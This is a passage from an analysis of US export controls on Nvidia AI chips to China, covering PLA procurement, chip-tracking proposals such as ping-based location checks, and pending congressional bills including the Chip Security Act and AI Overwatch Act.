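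The first claim is hard to reconcile with hundreds of PLA requests for Nvidia hardware. An army can distrust a foreign chip and still want it, especially for research on a machine not connected to weapons. The prices cast doubt on the claim about progress, since Chinese buyers would not pay three times the US price if the chips made no difference to them. But the prices are evidence about commercial developers, and Huang is more convincing when he says that a determined state can build weapons without Nvidia.

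In April 2026, two days before a House committee was due to debate a set of chip bills, McFaul and Bresnick set out the opposing case. They stress that the PLA not only orders chips directly but also uses models that Chinese companies trained on American hardware. In an August 2025 request, the PLA sought a system that would use a DeepSeek model to translate, analyse flight paths and compare images. In other requests, it sought DeepSeek models to help command groups of unmanned vehicles and to support "psychological attack" and propaganda. As far as they know, commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models, so they conclude that slowing those laboratories also slows the PLA.

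These documents establish what the PLA wants to do with the models, but they do not show that the systems work, and McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that policymakers are deciding with incomplete information. Slowing the laboratories would not necessarily weaken the military, because many of the military tasks, such as translation or summarising reports, may need only a model that is already available. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so later limits on chips cannot take the existing models away from the PLA.

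### What a few dozen chips can do

Northwestern Polytechnical's five rental contracts from 2026 add up to about 29 H100-equivalents, roughly 1/23,000 of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. A training run that would take 10,000 H100s three months would take the university's rented chips more than 80 years. Nvidia is right that nobody can build a leading model with the quantities in the published records.

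Running or adapting an existing model takes far fewer chips than training a new one. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s wanted to use a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 140 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the two that the university's management school ordered could hold the model and leave enough memory to run it. Eight could fine-tune it on military texts or serve a whole department.

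Many useful military programs are much smaller than that. Programs that recognise ships in satellite images or steer drones can be trained on a handful of chips. The computing power needed for simulations varies more. A few dozen A100s can shorten a study of one wing from weeks to days, but a full programme of aircraft or weapons design would normally use a supercomputer as well.

It is therefore reasonable to say that small orders help with research and trials, but not that each one is a step towards a new weapon. Their importance also depends on what other computing resources the buyer can use. Eight H200s may decide whether a project goes ahead at a laboratory without any accelerators, but may only be a convenience for an institute with access to a state supercomputing centre.

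### Civilian clusters and Chinese-made chips

The published orders would matter much less if military users could draw on civilian companies' larger clusters. Nothing technical prevents this, and a thousand H100-equivalents would be about 0.05% of the computing power that Epoch AI's figures imply for China. PLA units have asked to rent capacity, but there is no published record of one using a large commercial cluster to train a model. Secrecy may hide such cases, but it also gives the PLA a reason to keep its data out of commercial data centres.

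The other alternative is Chinese-made chips, which the PLA has security reasons to prefer. Nvidia still had 55% of the Chinese market in April 2026, according to The Standard. Freedom Bunker reports that large technology companies are moving much of their 2027 chip budgets to domestic suppliers such as Huawei.

The supply of Chinese AI chips has been poor for the largest jobs. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei aimed to make 400,000 Ascend 910 chips in 2025, and that the output was spread over many developers and contained many defects, which makes it hard to train very large models. These weaknesses matter less to a laboratory that needs eight chips, because it can replace a bad one and does not have to link thousands together. Chinese chips can therefore probably replace Nvidia's most easily in the small jobs that dominate the military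 records.

Software slows the switch to Chinese chips, because developers have written most AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and adapting them to run on Huawei chips takes work. That may be why some buyers still specify Nvidia products when a Chinese chip would be fast enough.

Licensed sales do not seem to have weakened Beijing's drive for domestic chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that H200 sales ease Chinese companies' shortage in the short term without changing that drive. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more sceptical about controls in general. It cites the growing value of small models and better algorithms, and expects that "any single point of control will be circumvented".

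The best policy depends on whether the PLA benefits more from civilian models or from buying chips directly. If it benefits mainly through companies such as DeepSeek, checking whether a buyer is military does little good, and it would be better to limit the total number of chips that China gets. End-user screening makes more sense against direct orders, but these are the chips for which the PLA already has the best substitutes.

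### Beijing's objections

China's government objects to the listings in principle and has long argued that Washington stretches the meaning of national security to hold back Chinese companies. Its Commerce Ministry made a similar complaint about the Affiliates Rule. China also denies the US allegation that a former Megaspeed executive has ties to Chinese intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*.

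The objection is somewhat persuasive where the evidence is weak. BIS can list a company on reasonable suspicion, without a hearing, and seldom publishes the facts it relied on. A commercial company with a few government customers can fairly ask what it did wrong. The objection is much less persuasive for PLA institutes and defence universities, whose military work is publicly known and whose orders have appeared on official Chinese procurement sites.

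Beijing's opposition has also weakened screening. It has helped keep the Affiliates Rule on hold and has probably discouraged BIS from listing more companies in China.

### Tracking the chips

The Chip Security Act, one of several remedies Congress is considering, targets servers that leave their declared site. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, it would require ways to verify where advanced chips are and require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion. The reporting duty would address a weakness in the Megaspeed case, where Nvidia may not have told the server makers that sold its products about its sales block.

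In a ping-based check, a computer at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within five milliseconds proves that the chip is within 750 kilometres. A computer in Johor, in southern Malaysia, could confirm that a server had not gone to Shenzhen, more than 2,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because network delays are common. A missing reply might mean that someone has smuggled the server, switched it off or left it in its box.

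CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, judges ping-based checks the best option if inspectors follow up on the leads. It expects the cost to be manageable but not trivial, and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several sales. That would address the problem in the four-sale example, in which each seller knows only the next buyer.

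The industry has disagreed about whether tracking is practical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a processor's location for government audits.

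The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March does not require pings. Rehman (2026), a writer with no legal training, notes in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead and would have up to a year to impose any mechanism. She argues that inspections should be random because owners could otherwise prepare for them. The alleged replicas in the Super Micro case support her argument.

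Tracking would do little about chips already in China, including the old A100s that universities still buy. A chip's location also does not identify its user. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for know-your-customer rules, which would require providers to find out who is using their chips. Such rules would be more useful than tracking for screening rentals.

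### Congressional review and more staff

The AI Overwatch Act deals mainly with vetting licensed buyers. Under the version in Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), BIS would have to send each proposed licence to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it, with the quantity and the end user's name. It would also have to certify that the government has no information that the buyer directly or indirectly supports China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. Existing licences would end, and BIS would have to refuse licences for all chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more.

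Officials could hardly sign that certificate for Tencent or Alibaba, which the Pentagon calls Chinese military companies. A little-known firm such as New Matrix might be certified if nobody had looked into it, because the certificate depends partly on what the government already knows. Congress could block a licence only by enacting a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The bill's greater benefit may be letting lawmakers see buyers' names before the chips leave. It would not affect smugglers, who do not apply for licences, and it excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards.

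The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier version of the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed it. Darrell Issa, a Republican who voted "present", warned that Congress "is not a good regulator" and feared that review at the end of the process would delay production.

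By early December both bills were close to passing. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that the House's version of the annual defence bill had no comparable provisions. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, reports that negotiators have since agreed to add them to the final text, and that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but both chambers still have to vote on this one.

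Accounts of the final AI Overwatch text differ. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips and limits on remote access, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. The package also includes the Match Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, making it harder for Chinese factories to replace Nvidia's products.

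| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Servers that leave their declared site | Remote users, and chips already in China |
| AI Overwatch Act | Weak vetting of licensed buyers | Smuggling, and buyers about whom officials know nothing |
| More BIS staff | Slow reviews and too few inspections | Visits that Beijing refuses, and delays caused by trade policy |

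All three bills in the package would give BIS more to do, but none is a staffing measure. Someone has to visit the data centre when a chip stops responding, and someone has to research the buyer before an official signs a certificate. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg article from April, mentions staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks.

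More investigators would help only if the Commerce Department acted on their work. According to New York Times reporting cited by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. BIS did not list the company for roughly another year.
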